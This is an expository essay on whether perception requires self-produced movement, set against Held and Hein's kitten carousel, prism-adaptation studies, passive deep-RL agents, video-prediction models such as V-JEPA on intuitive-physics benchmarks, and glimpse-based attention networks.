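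A latent action model can learn from a few action labels how commands map to changes in the picture. Whether this counts as mastery depends partly on how the system uses the mapping. A model that only labels old footage has the mapping but never uses it to act. A robot that uses it to steer well meets the standard that O'Regan and Noë apply to their missile, whose engineers also supplied its knowledge ready-made.

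One could also require a perceiver to correct its mapping from commands to sensory changes when that mapping stops working. The fly with the twisted head kept using the mapping that had worked before the experiment, even as it spun. People who look through prisms that shift the scene sideways make errors at first, then learn to correct them. To explain this, Held added a store to the efference-copy model. It holds pairs of past commands and the reafference that followed them, and recent pairs count for more. Requiring every perceiver to be able to relearn its mapping would be harsh, since it would probably exclude the fly even before its head was twisted. But labels from other agents can't provide this ability. If a robot's camera slips in its mount, film of a different robot won't reveal the slip, whereas the robot could detect it by moving and comparing what it sees with what it expected.

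## The kitten carousel and learning from passive exposure

Held's work with prisms led him to think that adults relearn how their movements change what they see only by making those movements themselves. He thought young animals first learn this in the same way, and he and Alan Hein tested the idea on kittens in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). Supporters of action-based theories often cite the experiment. It can also be compared to training models on video, because what half of the kittens saw depended mostly on another kitten's walking.

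### Ten pairs of kittens

Held and Hein attached two kittens from the same litter to opposite ends of a bar that turned on a central post, inside a drum with striped walls. The active kitten wore a harness and could walk, while the passive kitten rode in a small gondola. Chains and gears moved the gondola to match the active kitten's movements, so the stripes swept past both animals in nearly the same way. The passive kitten could move its head and legs, but moving its legs didn't move the gondola.

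Eight of the ten pairs lived in the dark until the active kitten was strong enough to pull the gondola, at 8 to 12 weeks of age. The other two pairs spent three hours a day in lit surroundings from 2 to 10 weeks of age, in holders that stopped them from walking. Every pair then spent three hours a day in the carousel and the rest of the day in the dark. The active kittens needed an average of about 30 hours in the carousel, or ten daily sessions, before they passed the first test. Bermejo and colleagues give the exposure as eight weeks, perhaps because two of the pairs spent that long in the holders.

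Held and Hein used three tests:

1. *Paw placement.* An experimenter holds the kitten and lowers it towards the edge of a table. A normal kitten stretches out its forepaws before it touches the surface.
2. *The visual cliff.* The kitten stands on a narrow bridge across a sheet of glass. A patterned surface lies just below the glass on one side and far below it on the other. A kitten that can tell the difference by sight steps down on the shallow side.
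3. *Blinking.* A normal kitten blinks when an object rushes towards its face.

The active kittens passed all three tests, and on the cliff they chose the shallow side every time. At the same stage, the passive kittens did not put out their paws or blink, and they stepped down on the two sides about equally often. Their pupils still reacted to light, their eyes followed moving objects, and they put out their paws when they felt a surface, so they weren't blind or paralysed. After two days of running free in a lit room, the passive kittens that Held and Hein retested could place their paws and avoid the deep side.

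### One eye that walked and one that rode

Hein, Held and Gower followed this up in 1970 with three experiments, which Bermejo and colleagues describe. In one, kittens rode passively before they had ever walked in the light. They later took considerably longer to learn to stretch out their limbs towards an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked. The ride therefore slowed their learning, and may have done so by teaching them that what they saw had nothing to do with what their legs did. This matters for the comparison with AI because a model trained on video has no legs and can't learn this false lesson.

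In one experiment, a kitten walked with one eye open, then rode passively with only the other eye open. When tested with the eye that had been open during walking, it stretched out its limbs and avoided the visual cliff, but it failed both tests with the other eye. This rules out the suggestion that riding makes kittens generally reluctant to move in response to what they see, since a reluctant kitten should have failed with either eye.

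Kittens that grow up unable to see their paws can use sight to find their way around. They will also extend a paw towards a surface, but they can't guide it accurately. In the third experiment, Hein and his colleagues let kittens see their paws with only one eye. The kittens could then guide their reaching with that eye but not with the other.

These results bear on an objection that Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, take from the earlier literature. The objection is that the passive kittens might have had the same visual experience as the active ones, but no chance to learn which motor commands should follow from it. They would then see the drop but not know how to avoid it.

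The experiment with two eyes doesn't refute this, because each eye might need its own link to the limbs. The reaching experiment supports it. A kitten that can walk around using one eye, but can't reach accurately with it, presumably sees well enough through that eye and lacks a particular connection between sight and paw. The failure to blink suggests that passive kittens lacked more than a link to their legs, but a blink is also a movement, so its absence doesn't show what they saw.

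Research on infants suggests the same. *Looking Away Before Moving Forward* found that infants' perception of optic flow changes drastically just before they start to move around by themselves, so at least some development of motion perception comes before locomotion. Bermejo and colleagues cite Karen Adolph's finding that infants who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling have to learn again when they start to walk. A drop looks much the same from a little higher up, so the new walkers probably still see it but need to learn what it means for a body that now moves differently.

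Brain anatomy also gives some support to the distinction between seeing and using sight. On an influential view, one pathway through the visual cortex, the *ventral* pathway, serves perception, and another, the *dorsal* pathway, serves the control of action. If so, passive rearing could have deprived the kittens of vision for action but left their perception intact. But Freud, Behrmann and Snow (2020), in *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, review evidence against such a clean division. For example, monkeys became worse at perceiving three-dimensional structure when researchers temporarily inactivated part of their dorsal pathway. A deficit in the system for action might therefore affect perception too, though results from adult monkeys are weak evidence about what the carousel kittens saw.

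### Walking and being wheeled

Held's experiments with adults tested whether people who could already see would adapt when a prism shifted the scene sideways. In 1958, he and Hein had people look at their own hand through a prism. Some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it for them, and some kept it still. Only those who moved the hand themselves learned to correct for the shift when they later marked where the corners of a square appeared to be.

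In a later experiment, people wore prisms while they either walked or sat in a wheelchair that an experimenter pushed. Only the walkers adapted. When Held and a colleague let the riders drive the wheelchair themselves, the riders still did not adapt. Held concluded that the feedback had to come from the behaviour that needed correcting. This condition is stricter than control over one's visual input, which the drivers had.

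Held and his colleagues also tested distortions that seem purely visual, using prisms that make straight lines look curved. Participants moved through a scene that contained only small, randomly placed spots, so no familiar straight edge could reveal the distortion. Those who walked compensated for it, and saw lines curve the opposite way when they took the prisms off. This aftereffect was much smaller in participants whom an experimenter wheeled along the same route. The difference is harder to explain as a failure to connect sight with limb movement, because the participants were judging how lines looked. This result is the best evidence from Held's programme that movement can alter perception itself.

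Other laboratories had trouble repeating the adaptation results. Bermejo and colleagues list several experiments that found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and others in which people adapted without moving at all. Even in Held's experiments, a few passive participants adapted partly or fully. Critics proposed that people adapt by noticing the gap between where the hand looks and feels to be. That gap is the same whether the person or the experimenter moves the hand. By the time the debate died down, the prevailing view was that active movement makes adaptation easier but isn't essential.

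### Kittens that watched toy cars

Richard Walk and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the carousel experiment in 1988. They suspected that the passive kittens had simply paid less attention, because the stripes going past had no connection with anything they did. They therefore gave kittens that couldn't walk something to hold their attention. Some sat still in front of a track where toy cars raced, and others rode in a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads and closed a small switch. Both groups later distinguished the shallow side of the visual cliff from the deep side, but kittens that had a similar amount of light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

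This is strong evidence that kittens can learn to respond to depth without walking. It doesn't show that they can learn without moving, because the kittens that watched the cars moved their heads a great deal. Head movements make near things shift against far ones, which provides information about depth. Froese and Ortiz-Garin suggest that these kittens were motivated enough to master the sensorimotor contingencies of their heads and eyes. Bermejo and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate the effect of attention from that of head movement, since a kitten that couldn't follow the cars with its head and eyes would presumably soon lose interest. But the passive kittens in the original carousel could also move their heads and eyes, so being able to move them was not enough for learning to respond to depth.

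In a later progress report, Hein wrote that kittens can't learn to reach by sight until they can walk by sight, and proposed that the development of both depends on eye movements. On this hypothesis, even the kitten in the gondola had begun that development, because its eyes were free to move. It was more passive than its partner, but much less passive than a network that receives a recording.

### What "active" means

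Bermejo and colleagues argue that "active" and "passive" are too crude for these experiments, and separate three dimensions of activity: *initiation* (starting a movement), *control* (adjusting it as it unfolds) and *monitoring* (paying attention to it and checking whether it is achieving its aim). A person can have one without the others. In an experiment two of them were running, an experimenter moved blindfolded people's arms towards a source of sound. Two participants looked equally passive, but one said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, while the other had followed every movement of his arm closely.

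The main experiments compare as follows:

| Learner | Started the movement | Controlled it | Learned or adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active kitten in the carousel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passive kitten in the carousel | Head, eyes and legs only | Head, eyes and legs only | No |
| Kitten in Walk's go-cart | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Kitten watching toy cars | Head, eyes and legs only | Head, eyes and legs only | Yes |
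| Person with prisms, walking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with prisms, pushed in a wheelchair | No | No | Mostly not |
| Person with prisms, driving the wheelchair | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither initiation nor control of the body's movement consistently accompanies learning. Monitoring fits the kitten results better, but it can't explain why the people who drove the wheelchair failed to adapt, since steering requires attention. Learning a new skill and correcting an old one may have different requirements. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that driving a wheelchair was too unfamiliar for the drivers to adapt in the time available, and predict that they would adapt eventually. They also expect people who are used to wheelchairs to adapt faster, which could be tested.

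### Which causal claim the experiments support

Bermejo and colleagues also apply the distinction between enabling and constitutive roles to perceptual learning. They call the role of self-produced movement *contextual* if it affects learning but learning can happen without it.

For walking, the evidence supports only the contextual claim. Walk's kittens learned without walking, and people in several prism experiments adapted while being moved passively. The enabling claim may still be true of some smaller movement, such as turning the head or eyes, because the kittens in all these experiments could make such movements. It may also be true of particular skills. For example, a kitten may have to see its paw move to learn to guide it by sight.

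The sensorimotor account makes the constitutive claim that action, or a grasp of its effects, is part of perceiving. The carousel experiments can't establish this. They varied what kittens had done and measured what they could do later, which can show that past activity caused a skill but not that the activity was part of it. Bermejo and colleagues argue that a learner has to be doing something for anything to count as success or failure for it. This is plausible for reaching, where the paw hits or misses. However, they include activity that is almost entirely invisible, as when a paralysed patient learns to control a computer through brain signals. The more such activity they count, the harder it is for any experiment to find a learner without it. Their claim is also about learning, and the constitutive claim is a further one about perceiving.

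A better test of that further claim would give two perceivers the same movements and sensations but let only one of them control the movements. The carousel didn't do this, because the passive kitten's own leg movements had no regular relation to what it saw. A recent version with pairs of mice in virtual reality has the same flaw. Each mouse walked on a ball in front of a screen, but only one mouse's walking controlled what both saw. The visual cortex developed abnormally in the other mouse. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that this mouse lacked both control and any regular connection between its movements and its view, and either lack could explain the abnormal development.

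Froese and Ortiz-Garin removed this fault in an experiment with 35 pairs of people. Each person had a device that vibrated according to the distance of nearby objects, and a bar joined each pair's devices so that they moved together. One person moved the bar, while the other rested a hand on their device and followed its movement. Both then judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. Froese and Ortiz-Garin found no evidence that controlling the movement made a difference beyond producing it. This counts only mildly against the constitutive claim, because several participants reported strategies that didn't involve perceiving space, and adults may no longer need what they once needed in order to learn.

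### A machine that learns from another machine's play

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the carousel for game-playing programs. They paired an active agent with a passive one, both networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The active agent played an Atari game, and both agents learned from the record of its play, using the same batches in the same order. The record included the screen, the actions and the rewards, so the passive agent had much more information than a network that learns from video alone.

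Ostrovski and colleagues found that, across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn to play well from data that its partner had learned from successfully. After 100 million steps of play, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. Pong was an exception among the four games they studied most closely. It has only three actions, and a wrong move often does no lasting harm.

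Each agent estimates the future reward for every available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that in some situation moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 2, but an agent expects 12 from moving right. If the active agent makes this mistake, it moves right, gets 2, and lowers its estimate. If only the passive agent makes the mistake, the active agent keeps moving left. The shared record then contains almost no examples of moving right that could correct the passive agent's estimate, so the passive agent moves right when it later plays for itself.

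Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to this lack of data about actions the active agent rarely takes, together with the tendency of deep networks to guess badly about such actions. The agents' errors could also grow because they learn partly from their own earlier estimates, but the gap shrank only a little when the passive agent learned from the active agent's estimates instead. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Having the active agent make more random moves narrowed the gap, as one would expect if the problem were missing data.

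In one experiment, they made an exact copy of an agent that already played well, then trained the copy on games played by the original, which they kept fixed. The copy quickly became much worse at all but the easiest games. In one version, the copy was trained only to predict the rewards that followed each recorded move. It learned to predict them accurately but still played terribly. So an agent can predict the outcomes of recorded moves well and still be badly wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

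When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap narrowed substantially, and when half did, the gap disappeared. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, by Zhixuan Lin and colleagues (2024), reports a related problem in groups of agents that share their experience. Individual members did worse than an agent trained alone. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the small share of the data that each member had produced itself.

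However, the agent doesn't always have to produce the missing information itself. In another experiment, the passive agent learned to copy the active agent's estimates for every action, including those the active agent had not taken. This closed most of the gap, and in some games all of it. Much larger and more varied records also help. Ostrovski and colleagues note that earlier agents succeeded after learning from an entire training history of 200 million steps, whereas theirs drew on only the latest million at any time. Their result supports the contextual claim better than the enabling one, although they conclude that learning to act usually requires some interaction.

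The experiment also doesn't answer the objection about sight and limbs. Ostrovski and colleagues say that Held and Hein's passive kittens failed to acquire adequate visual acuity, but neither the three kitten tests nor the Atari scores measured acuity. The passive agent might represent the ball and paddle well and be wrong only about what to do. When it used all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only the last layer passively, it played as well as the active agent. This could mean that passive training had given it poor visual features, or, as Ostrovski and colleagues think, that training fewer layers made wild guesses less likely.

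### Films of someone else's childhood

If passive exposure mainly impairs action, networks trained on recordings of another's experience should do better at recognising things than at acting. Head-camera recordings of infants allow a test of recognition. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of unlabelled video from a single child. The best reached roughly 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video, together with the words people spoke to the child. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These networks learned a good deal about what things look like, but the videos were far more favourable material for learning than the stripes the passive kittens saw from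 the gondola.

The child had also determined much of what the film showed by turning towards what interested her, picking things up and holding them close, so that one toy often filled the picture. In a 2018 study, Sven Bambach and colleagues recorded toddlers and their parents in the same room and trained networks on what each had seen. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised objects significantly better, apparently because toddlers get many large, clear views of objects along with a wide range of unusual ones. A network trained on such a film is passive, but the child's activity shaped its data.

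Newly hatched chicks allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can control everything the chicks see. In 2013, Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was an image on a screen, turning back and forth through 60°. Most of the chicks later recognised it from viewpoints they had never seen. They could walk about freely, but walking round a flat screen doesn't reveal the back of the object on it. So they learned to recognise the object from new angles without controlling how it turned. This is some evidence against the view that such knowledge has to come from one's own movement, though a defender of that view could say that the chicks' other movements had prepared them to interpret the turning.

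Pandey, Wood and Wood reported in 2023 that networks could solve the same recognition task after learning from simulated views of a chick's chamber. The networks controlled nothing, but the images came from a simulated agent that had moved around. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Object Recognition*, also from 2023, the same group placed active agents in virtual copies of the chambers. These agents chose their own movements and learned partly from a built-in reward for curiosity. Like chicks, they came to prefer the object they had grown up with, but they mostly failed to recognise it from new viewpoints. This isn't a clean comparison with the passive networks, because the active agents also had to learn how to move and they learned by a different method. But controlling its own input clearly doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn more from it than a network learns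 from a recording.

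## Whether predicting video without acting is enough

A network can recognise a ball in a recording without being able to predict what the ball will do next. Video predictors learn to make such predictions, and some of their developers expect them to learn how the physical world works in the process. These models never act on anything, so their results are good evidence of how much a passive model can learn.

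### Pixels, codes and noise

Some video predictors, such as VideoMAE, fill in the hidden parts of a clip as pixels. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values. Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day. The ball's path is fairly predictable, but the thousands of pixels that show fluttering leaves are not, and they all count towards the error. As with the mug's hidden handle, the network gets the lowest error by predicting a blur for the leaves.

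V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, predicts an internal code instead:

1. A program hides large blocks of a clip, leaving a visible part, V.
2. An encoder, f, turns V into a code.
3. A predictor, p, uses this code to predict the code of the hidden part, H.
4. A second encoder, f̄, supplies the target code for H.
5. Training adjusts f and p to reduce |p(f(V)) − f̄(H)|, the absolute difference between prediction and target. The weights of f̄ are a running average of those of f, as with DINO's teacher.

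Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that the encoder can keep what is predictable and discard low-level detail, such as the leaves. It could also discard everything, since a code that was the same for every clip would be perfectly predictable. The slowly changing second encoder helps prevent this.

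Many video generators start from noise, as Zero-1-to-3 does. One common method mixes random noise Z₀ with a compressed clip Z₁ to get Zₜ = (1 − t)Z₀ + tZ₁, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network v learns to predict the direction from the noise to the clip by minimising the average of |v(Zₜ, t) − (Z₁ − Z₀)|². To make a new clip, the generator starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions.

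Nothing in these formulas stands for an action, whether recorded or inferred.

### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists use the *violation-of-expectation* method to study what infants expect. They show infants a possible event and an impossible one, and measure which they look at longer. Researchers can test a video predictor the same way, measuring its prediction error instead of looking time. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one clip, but never reappears in a matching clip. The model passes if its error is larger for the impossible clip, and it would pass half the time by chance.

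Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA passed on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. A later version of VideoMAE and two vision-language models did little better than untrained networks. On IntPhys, even a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of unique video scored over 70% for every property considered. V-JEPA was good at detecting that objects had vanished, but no better than untrained networks at collisions. Garrido and colleagues note that it predicts "only as an observer", and suggest that a system might have to interact with objects to learn about interactions.

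Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, introduced a harder test with realistic scenes, longer disappearances and moving cameras. Each scene has four clips, arranged so that a movement that is possible in one setting is impossible in another. For example, a ball may roll straight on if the path is clear, but not if there is a brick in the way. The scores are percentages, with chance at 50:

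| Viewer | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (vision-language model) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The main-set scores overstate the models' performance, because each is the best of several runs with different settings. But the original V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it may fail partly because it no longer has information about the hidden object. Training on more video doesn't seem to solve the problem. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of it, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). A newer version, V-JEPA 2.1, is meant to be more sensitive to interactions.

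In some IntPhys 2 clips, the camera turns away from an object and then back, so the object leaves view as it would for someone who looked away. These clips are the closest in the benchmark to a test of sensorimotor regularities. The models did not do consistently better or worse on them than on the others, but their scores were so near chance that a difference would be hard to detect.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on three children's heads. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. They suggest that children may learn physics by relating their own movements to what they see, and that models may need records of movement too. Their experiment doesn't test this, since none of their models had such records. The recordings also covered only a small part of what the children saw.

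### What the prediction error measures

The error may be larger on the impossible clip for reasons unrelated to its being impossible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* by simulating a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, so each outcome was physically possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

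V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both in mid-air and on a solid platform. The model therefore seemed to detect the ball that hung in mid-air, but its error was lower for a ball that fell through the platform than for one that landed on it. When Hristov and colleagues used a fixed error threshold to sort clips into possible and impossible, they wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip of a ball landing on the platform. In a separate test, clips that repeated a single frame tended to produce more error than the original moving clips. The error may partly reflect how rarely everything stops in ordinary video.

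Where the error occurs also matters. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared a model's error in the marked region with its error over the whole picture. For an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on infants' head-camera video, the two measures gave different results on 28.7% of 150 pairs. But each measure was right less than half the time, so this version had little grasp of physics for either to detect. By the end of training, the results differed on only about 11% of pairs.

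Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Garrido and colleagues chose the amount of earlier video that gave the best result for each property, and reported 66% for V-JEPA on GRASP. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used fixed settings and reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, although the two tests may have used different versions of the model.

The error does seem to carry some information about physics. *PhysForce* (2026) cites work in which developers rewarded video generators for clips that V-JEPA predicted with little error. The generators' clips then looked more plausible to people and matched real experiments better. The error could still be a poor test of whether a given event is possible.

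### What generators draw and what they encode

The Physics-IQ benchmark tests a video generator's physics using clips of 66 real experiments, each filmed from three angles and carried out twice. The generator receives the beginning of a clip and a description of the scene, and continues the clip for five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real clips. Because a real experiment never repeats exactly, the highest expected score is based on how closely the two takes match.

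In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the 198 test clips had unclear descriptions and 59 had irrelevant changes in the picture. The ranking of six generators changed substantially after they corrected these problems and revised the scoring, so small differences in earlier scores mean little.

Other benchmarks test whether particular aspects of a clip are correct. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects but only 0.69 for physics, and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. *MMGR* (2025), which used different prompts, put physics accuracy at 86% for Sora 2 and 71% for Veo 3. Both generators date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

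Generators may also encode more physics than their videos show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three generators backwards, from existing clips to noise, and trained simple probes on their internal states to tell possible events from impossible ones. On IntPhys and InfLevel together, a probe on the generator WAN was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for a probe on V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed clips the generators started from did no better than chance, so the information must have emerged in the generators' processing. But like the tests of DINOv2 for depth, these results show only that a probe can extract the information, and the generators still produce videos of events that break the same physical laws.

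### Green, yellow, red

Even perfect prediction might not amount to knowledge of the world. The dispute about this began with language models. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2024) credit these models with *instrumental knowledge*, which they define by a set of abilities. They think a language model could also have some degree of the *worldly* knowledge that people have, depending on how far its abilities incorporate a structured model of the world.

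Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reply with the example of someone who sees coloured lights on a wall repeat in the order green, yellow, red. She can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of prediction from observations can provide the notion of making something happen. They add that "instrumental knowledge" usually means knowing what difference one's own actions make, which they think a predictor lacks.

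Rafiee and Sutton apply the example to video generators. A generator can continue the sequence while the traffic light works, but they say it has "nothing to fall back on" when the light fails or when someone has to trigger a crossing signal, stop the traffic or find the fault. An enactive system, which perceives by acting, could intervene and explore. The claim about generators is too strong if it concerns what they can draw, because their training videos presumably include broken lights and people pressing buttons. A better objection is that footage may not show which regularities would still hold if someone intervened.

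Suppose a camera films a pedestrian crossing where the button does nothing and a sensor triggers the walk signal whenever someone is waiting. Over 100 cycles of the lights, people wait in 50 and press the button in 45 of those. The signal follows every press, but comes in only 5 of the 55 cycles without one. A press therefore predicts the signal very well. But if an engineer triggered the button remotely at random times, the signal would follow only half the time, as it would have anyway. In standard notation, P(signal | press) = 1 but P(signal | do(press)) = 0.5, where do(press) means that someone triggers the button regardless of whether anyone is waiting.

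The 5 cycles in which people waited without pressing the button help a little, because they show that the signal can come without a press. But the film never shows a press with nobody waiting, so the button might work too.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, explain why an animal has an advantage. They also describe brains as generative models, but an animal's model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its actions, because its survival depends on them. The animal constantly tests its model by acting, and they consider this testing essential to genuine understanding. Training also tests a video predictor, by comparing each prediction with the recording, but the predictor can't choose which tests it gets. A person who wondered about the button could choose her own test, by sending her friends away and pressing it from a distance with a stick.

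### Models as tools

Goddu and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on what models learn. They say models are tools, not agents, and tools know nothing. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. Language models likewise perform people's tasks rather than their own, so on this view they can't know anything.

If this is right, the physics benchmarks are irrelevant. Control over a body is irrelevant too, since a delivery robot also performs other people's tasks. But serving someone else's purposes doesn't seem to rule out knowledge. A guide dog can know the way to the shops even though people trained it to take its owner there. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a dog has needs of its own. That difference may be important, but if it is, a video predictor is disqualified because it has no needs, rather than because it doesn't move.

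The premise also goes well beyond the 2001 account. O'Regan and Noë credit their missile with "mastery", though they put the word in quotation marks, even though the missile is a tool.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network could learn how to discover causes just from records of another program's experiments. The simulated system had five variables, A to E, with new causal links in each episode. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a target variable as high as possible. The network learned to imitate records of what the expert did.

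D never affected E in these records. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in systems where D had a strong effect on E. It carried out the experiments, used the new link and got close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than simpler rules did, such as repeating the move that had given the highest value. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on only those, even when it had never seen that set of five.

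Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, did something similar in a written puzzle about which property of an object earned a reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, it could find the answer when the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations.

This is good evidence that a system can learn a way to find causes before it has ever intervened. But the records contained the expert's interventions, with every action labelled, and the network had to act for itself at test time. It did not succeed when it could only observe. The simulated systems were also small and simple.

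Lampinen and colleagues point out that data from an experiment are still experimental data when someone reads them in a scientific paper. Video likewise records interventions, since it often shows people pushing, dropping and breaking things. But it rarely records why they acted. If people press a crossing button only when they are waiting to cross, their presses are interventions, but they make a poor experiment because every press coincides with someone waiting.

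Goddu and colleagues write that the human concept of cause develops from experience of "our own and others' goal-directed actions". This allows for some learning from other people's interventions, even if they think a mere predictor can't learn that way.

### A person watching a film

The case against video predictors often runs together three claims:

- Prediction is not causal knowledge.
- Causal knowledge requires one's own interventions.
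- Perception requires causal knowledge of one's own movements.

A person watching a film can't steer the camera or touch anything in the scene. If the film shows an unfamiliar machine on which a lamp always flashes just before a drawer opens, the viewer soon learns to predict the drawer from the lamp, but doesn't know whether the lamp plays any part in opening it. A viewer or a video predictor can therefore learn to predict an event without learning what causes it.

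Then a character removes the lamp and the drawer opens anyway. The viewer learns that the drawer doesn't need the lamp to open, though she hasn't touched the machine. So a person can gain causal knowledge of a particular thing without intervening on it herself. But perhaps she understands what the character did only because she has removed things herself. Lampinen and colleagues' network is some evidence against this, since it learned how to experiment before it had acted, but Goddu and colleagues would deny that it understands anything.

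The claim about perception concerns a different kind of knowledge, that of how one's own movements change sensory input. A hoverfly must take account of its own turning, but presumably knows nothing about why drawers open. A video predictor might get every collision and fall right and still have no knowledge of how its own movements would change its input, since it makes none. The claim about perception therefore doesn't follow from the other two, and V-JEPA's scores of 98% and 54% don't test it.

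The film viewer does have this knowledge. The apparatus-related laws hold for her eyes just as they would if she were looking at a real street. The object-related laws hold for the screen but not for the cars in the picture. If she leans sideways, the outline of the screen changes slightly, but she doesn't see round the cars. When the camera moves round a car, she sees its appearance change, but the change doesn't depend on her own movements.

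Yet she can surely see which way a car is facing, so perceiving this can't require her to control how the car looks as she watches. As with the photograph of the mug, a sensorimotor theorist can appeal to what she learned earlier by moving around real objects. On O'Regan and Noë's view of paralysis, her past control over her visual input would be enough even if a drug kept her eyes still for the whole film.

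Unlike a person watching a film, a video predictor has no moving eyes and no past experience of acting. No human case matches this, because nobody has spent a whole life watching films with motionless eyes. Even the kitten in the gondola could move its eyes and head. A film viewer also chooses where on the screen to look and sees little detail elsewhere, whereas a video predictor in use normally receives every part of each frame.

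## Attention, glimpses and zoom tools as control over visual input

Some vision-language models can request an enlarged view of part of a picture before they answer a question about it, much as a film viewer can choose where on the screen to look. This puts pressure on the second premise of the argument against passive models, that such a model makes no movements that change its input. Researchers call this kind of selection "attention", but they use the word for three different things:

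- *Weighting:* a network gives some parts of the input it already has more influence than others.
- *Sampling:* a system chooses which part of a stored image it will receive next.
- *Moving a sensor:* a system turns an eye or a camera towards something in the world.

### What each kind of attention changes

Transformers, the networks behind most vision-language models, weight their input by *self-attention*. For each patch i of a picture, the network computes three lists of numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The patch's new code is a weighted average of all the values:

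outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of each key. If a picture had only three patches, and their scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d for patch i were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The weighting does not change the picture. Each patch has its own set of weights, so there is no single place the network attends to.

O'Regan and Noë count shifts of attention as well as shifts of the eye, so self-attention isn't ruled out merely because it leaves the input unchanged. A person can attend to something at the edge of her visual field while her eyes stay still. But she can choose to do this to find something out, whereas a network's attention weights follow automatically from its input. The comparison is a little closer for a vision-language model, because the user's question also affects the weights.

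Sampling changes the network's next input but leaves the stored image as it was. Only moving a sensor changes which light the system records.

### A network that takes glimpses

Rafiee and Sutton credit Whitehead and Ballard with showing, around 1990, that an agent can learn a policy for what to sense next. In 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built a neural network on this principle, the recurrent attention model. It classifies a picture without ever receiving all of it at full resolution:

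1. A program cuts out a small, sharp patch around a chosen location. It also cuts out larger patches around the same point and shrinks them to the same size, which gives a blurred view of the surroundings.
2. The network combines these patches with the coordinates of the location.
3. It uses the result to update an internal state, which it carries from one glimpse to the next.
4. It computes a promising next location from this state, then picks a point at random near it.
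5. After a fixed number of glimpses it names a category, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The model learns where to look from reward, without being told which locations to choose. Training adjusts it in proportion to (R − b)∇log π(ℓ), where R is the reward, b is the reward it usually gets and π(ℓ) is the probability of the locations it chose. This makes a sequence of locations more likely if it led to a better result than usual. On handwritten digits surrounded by clutter, the model made fewer errors than a convolutional network that processed the whole picture.

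The coordinates in the second step matter for the sensorimotor account because a sensorimotor contingency relates the location a model chooses to the resulting patch. Unlike DINO, a glimpse model receives both.

AdaptiveNN, which Yulin Wang and colleagues published in 2025, starts with a coarse view of the whole picture, inspects selected regions, and learns when to stop. Its main benefit, saving computation, is instrumental, since a network with enough computing power could process the whole picture in full detail.

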